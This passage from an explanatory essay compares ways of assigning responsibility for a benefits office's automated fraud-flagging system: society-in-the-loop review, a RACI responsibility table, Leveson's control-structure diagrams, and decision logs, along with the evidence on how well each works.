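For the benefits office, this raises the question of how many wrongful suspensions to accept to catch one more fraud. The staff cannot settle it by reading files more carefully. Claimants and taxpayers have a stake in the answer, and under Rahwan's approach they would have a say in it.

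The approach doesn't help with an individual case, because "society" can't promptly review the file of a claimant who has lost her benefit. Rahwan also describes practical obstacles. Lawyers and ethicists can identify moral problems but can't always state their expectations in a form that engineers can implement, and engineers can't always describe a system's behaviour in a form that ethicists can check. Even "fairness" has many mathematical definitions.

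Rahwan and his colleagues ran a public survey about the dilemmas that self-driving cars might face, and had collected more than 30 million decisions by 2017. The survey shows that researchers can gather opinions about trade-offs at this scale, but not that a system built on those opinions would behave better, or that anyone would be accountable if it didn't.

### A responsibility-assignment table

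Project managers often use a table, usually called RACI ("responsible, accountable, consulted, informed"), that lists tasks and names the people who do each one, answer for it, must be consulted, and must be informed. "Responsible" here means only that the person does the work. By convention, exactly one person answers for each task. The benefits office might draw up this table.

| Task | Does the work | Answers for it | Consulted | Informed |
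|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what the model predicts | Data scientist | Head of office | Caseworker | Supervisor |
| Set the threshold | Manager | Head of office | Data scientist, caseworker | Supervisor |
| Review a flagged claim | Caseworker | Supervisor | Claimant | Manager |
| Approve a suspension | Supervisor | Supervisor | Caseworker | Claimant |
| Decide an appeal | Appeals officer | Appeals officer | Claimant | Supervisor |
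| Check past outcomes before retraining | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The last row is the most useful. Everyone in the office could have assumed that a colleague was checking the archive, which recorded 68 honest people as frauds. Writing the task down makes it obvious that nobody has been assigned to it, and assigning someone might take one meeting. The second row might also have led the office to include the caseworker in the decision to lower the threshold, in time for her to object that she had no spare hours.

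The rule of one accountable person per task directly addresses the problem of many hands, but it can misrepresent how a decision works. If the office requires both approvals, the caseworker can stop a suspension just as the supervisor can, yet only the supervisor is accountable for it. The table would look the same if either approval were enough. It also leaves out time and what each person sees.

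A more serious risk is that filling in a name is easy, while giving that person authority may be hard. The office could write the caseworker's name beside "reduce wrongful suspensions" without giving her any say over the threshold or her own hours. It would then have made her a crumple zone before anything went wrong. Wide use of such tables shows that managers find them convenient, but it isn't evidence that the tables reduce errors or make blame fairer.

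### A control-structure diagram

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, revived the use of the control loop to describe organisations. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she treats accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of broken parts and individual mistakes. An analyst draws a box for each person, group or machine that controls something. Arrows pointing down represent instructions and other control actions, and arrows pointing up represent feedback. Each controller also has a model of the process it controls, and that model may be wrong or out of date.

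The benefits office could be drawn in a diagram with several levels. The table lists what some of its arrows might contain.

| Controller | What the controller can change | Feedback received | Feedback missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The caseworker's load, through the threshold and staff hours | Number of frauds found | Time spent per file, number of honest people suspended |
| Caseworker | Which claims reach the supervisor | Score and claim file | Results of appeals |
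| Supervisor | Whether payment stops | The caseworker's referral | Claims that the caseworker cleared |
| Appeals officer | Whether payment resumes | Complaints | Wrongful suspensions that nobody complains about |
| Data scientist | What the model learns | Recorded outcomes | Which recorded frauds were honest people |

The manager's row shows how she could keep lowering the threshold in good faith. She saw more frauds caught but received no figures on the harm to honest claimants. Uber recorded its operators but rarely watched the recordings, so in practice this feedback arrow carried almost no information.

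Analysts who use Leveson's approach then ask how each control action could cause harm. Somebody might fail to take it, or might take it in the wrong circumstances, at the wrong time, in the wrong order, or for too long or too short a time. A suspension lasts too long if the claimant wins her appeal but nobody restarts the payments. Lowering the threshold before hiring another caseworker puts the two actions in the wrong order.

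This description contains the most about order, information and authority of those compared here. It also takes the most work, and the analyst can easily draw the official process instead of what people actually do. Two arrows from the caseworker and the supervisor to the payment don't show whether both approvals are needed, so somebody still has to write down the rule. Because Leveson wants analysts to ask why people's decisions made sense to them at the time, the diagram is more useful for finding repairs than for settling who deserves blame.

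Published comparisons with older methods of safety analysis tend to be based on the number of hazards that analysts find on paper. That is relevant evidence, but finding more hazards does not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Railway regulation shows how an organisation might test a diagram against practice. According to Crootof and colleagues, the US Federal Railroad Administration's rules require companies to write down their assumptions about human performance so that somebody can later check their accuracy. If the benefits office had recorded that a proper review takes thirty minutes, the lower threshold would have contradicted that written assumption on its first day.

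### Whether records connect people to outcomes

All these descriptions can become documents that nobody consults, and a log of actual decisions might help keep them accurate. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a record that traces information from its source through a system's recommendation and action to the effects, with an entry each time one AI agent hands work to another. The benefits office could extend the idea to its staff and record what the supervisor had in front of her when she approved a suspension. This would help establish what she knew, which affects how much she is to blame, but it could not show what she read carefully.

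There is little evidence that such mechanisms work in practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of ways to apply responsible AI principles in working machine-learning systems, including audit logs, monitoring and approval steps. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions or over long periods. The mechanisms also rarely linked a system's actions to the people accountable for them.

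The selection of studies was fairly subjective. Two reviewers judged 455 full texts with low agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.28, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement) and settled their differences by discussion. The review was also about engineering tools, and did not compare role lists, responsibility tables or control diagrams. Researchers could compare these directly without much difficulty by giving groups of auditors different descriptions of the same benefits office, one of them just the words "two humans in the loop", and counting how many groups work out that the manager could have prevented the suspension.
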